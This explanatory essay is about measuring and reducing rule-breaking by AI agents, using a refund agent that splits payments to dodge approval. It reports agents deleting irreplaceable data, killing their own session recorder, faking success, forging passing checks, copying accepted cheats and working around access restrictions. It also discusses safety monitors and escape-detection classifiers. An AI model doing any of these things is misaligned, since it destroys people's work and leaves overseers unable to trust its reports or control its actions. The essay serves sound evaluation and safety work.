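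Suppose testers run 10,000 refunds over the limit, with an approver who always replies within a minute, and the agent skips the approval five times. The rate of 0.05 percent measures how often the agent forgets approval. It is a poor guide to the agent's behavior on a weekend when nobody answers, because the tests never gave the agent a reason to split a payment to avoid waiting. Voting may not help either, since three copies of the agent waiting for the same approver all have the same reason to avoid the wait.

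Training can make cheating worse because developers train agents partly by rewarding results that pass a check, which can reinforce any behaviour that passes.

The shop can't read an agent's intentions from its log, but it can change one thing at a time and see whether the agent's behavior changes. Running the request again will usually get rid of a slip. Repeating the limit next to the payment tool should prevent most misreadings. If the agent still splits payments with the limit shown there, but stops when the approver replies promptly, the shop should treat the split payments as violations, whatever happened inside the model.

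### Unsafe actions in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions in the runs they had collected for TRAVERSE, including those that counted as solved. They used a keyword search to find candidates. AI judges then read the whole run and decided whether each action was necessary, whether it was reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75 percent were irreversible, and in 97 percent of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Most destroyed files, data or databases. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. In another such run, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session.

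The average run lengths imply about 78,000 steps in total, or one unsafe action in roughly 1,200 steps. This rate isn't very useful, because most steps give an agent no reason to delete anything. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent cleared files or freed resources to continue. A better denominator would be the number of times an agent ran short of space, including the times it found a safe way to carry on.

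The count of 65 is uncertain too. The two AI judges disagreed more about unsafe actions than about the other things they assessed, and a simple pattern-matching search misses 77 percent of the cases.

Many of these actions may have been mistakes rather than violations. An agent that deletes a directory without mentioning any risk may have assumed that nobody needed it. Faked success is harder to explain as a mistake. Some agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to expose them. Rahman and colleagues started with 88 categories of mistake and discovered faked success only by reading the cases that fitted none of them. A THERP analyst who tries to list every possible error before looking at any runs could easily miss it.

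### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

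Each model's score is the average of its cheating rates in the 25 scenarios. The last column below follows from that average, since the rate in any scenario cannot exceed 100 percent.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Fewest scenarios in which it can have cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

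GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent could mean that it cheated in 20 percent of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would then see a much higher cheating rate than the average. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score can't come from a few unusual scenarios, because it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and the three Google models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a shop shouldn't assume that one model's cheating rate will apply to another, even one from the same supplier. The scores also weight every scenario equally, which makes them better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent would cheat on refunds.

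### Incidents without a denominator

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction on data access, and in others it submitted a form when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

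Examples like these show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the job properly. These counts don't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many times agents had the same opportunity and behaved well. HERA's reports on nuclear incidents have the same limitation.

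### The case for treating cheating like other failures

Testers can measure cheating much as they measure other failures if they define it and count the opportunities for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable cheats into terminal tasks, so software can tell when an agent has used one. Studies that rely on AI monitors are less certain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

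Testers can also measure how conditions change the rate. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in situations where they could do things that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message or dismissing a security incident. The study varied 12 conditions independently across 11 test environments and collected more than 600,000 samples. Its statistical model multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a factor for each condition, as SPAR-H's correction does.

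The conditions with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict between the agent's goal and what people wanted, explicit instructions against misbehaviour, and instructions about acting independently. Järviniemi and colleagues put more weight on these relative effects than on absolute rates. The behaviour typically never occurred in their first tests, so they changed the tests until it did. The resulting rates depend on those changes and don't describe ordinary use.

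Tuning can also mislead testers about what causes misbehavior. Suppose a scenario includes a threat to replace the agent, and testers keep adjusting the scenario until the agent misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, the agent will probably misbehave less, but perhaps only because they tuned everything else with the threat present. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of conditions and on randomly chosen models.

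### Why past rates may not predict future ones

Agents may cheat much more after seeing another agent do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Cheating rose to 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

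The effect carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the scale that Yang and Park use for dependence, the effect of a cheating neighbour is 43 percent, close to THERP's high level. The cheating rate was also 22 times as high among agents with a cheating neighbour, far more than the doubling that HEART allows for an incentive.

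In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. If the shop's agents share a record of past refunds, they could copy a split payment even after a manager has refused it. The shop should remove such examples from the record as well as refusing them.

An agent might also behave differently when it detects a test, which would widen the usual gap between tests and real use. The evidence is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic edited the transcript of an earlier incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took the harmful actions. This suggests that the model's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain the incident, but one transcript can't show how much such cues matter in general. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, hints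 that people would review the agent's actions were not among the conditions with the largest effects.

Retraining can raise or lower the cheating rate. If a developer trains a model not to cheat on a particular test, the model may stop cheating altogether, or it may stop only on tasks like those in the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A shop that sends the model's supplier the tests the model failed should withhold some for the same reason.

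### Measuring the rate under different incentives

The shop could find out how much these concerns matter by varying the agent's incentives in a crossed experiment. It might run refunds over the limit with and without a target for closing cases, and with an approver who either replies promptly or never replies. The table gives invented rates of split payments:

| | Approver replies | Approver never replies |
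|---|---|---|
| No target | 0.1% | 2% |
| Target for closing cases | 1% | 17% |

The four rates average 5 percent, which doesn't match the rate in any of the situations. Multiplying the odds for the two conditions predicts the 17 percent rate almost exactly, so in this example the shop could use one factor for each condition. If all four rates had been close to 0.1 percent, the shop could have treated split payments much like an accidental error, at least under these incentives.

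High rates also take fewer runs to detect, so it makes sense to test the strongest incentives first. In the bottom-right cell, 20 runs would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one split payment. In the top-left cell, the shop should expect only about three split payments in 3,000 runs.

The shop would then repeat the experiment with each new model and with different signs that the agent is in a test. It could also leave out one incentive, such as a customer's threat to post a bad review, and try to predict its effect from the others. If the factors stayed similar across several models, the shop could use them as a starting estimate for the next one. If the rates changed but the same conditions always led to the most rule-breaking, the shop would still know where to put its checks. If the ranking of conditions also changed, only the newest model's results would be of much use.

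No set of tests can include every incentive an agent will meet, so the shop should also make violations harder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs and alerts a person. The shop could more simply have the payment tool apply the $200 limit to the total refunded on each order. Splitting a payment would then no longer get round the limit, but the shop should rerun the experiment to see whether the agent finds another way.
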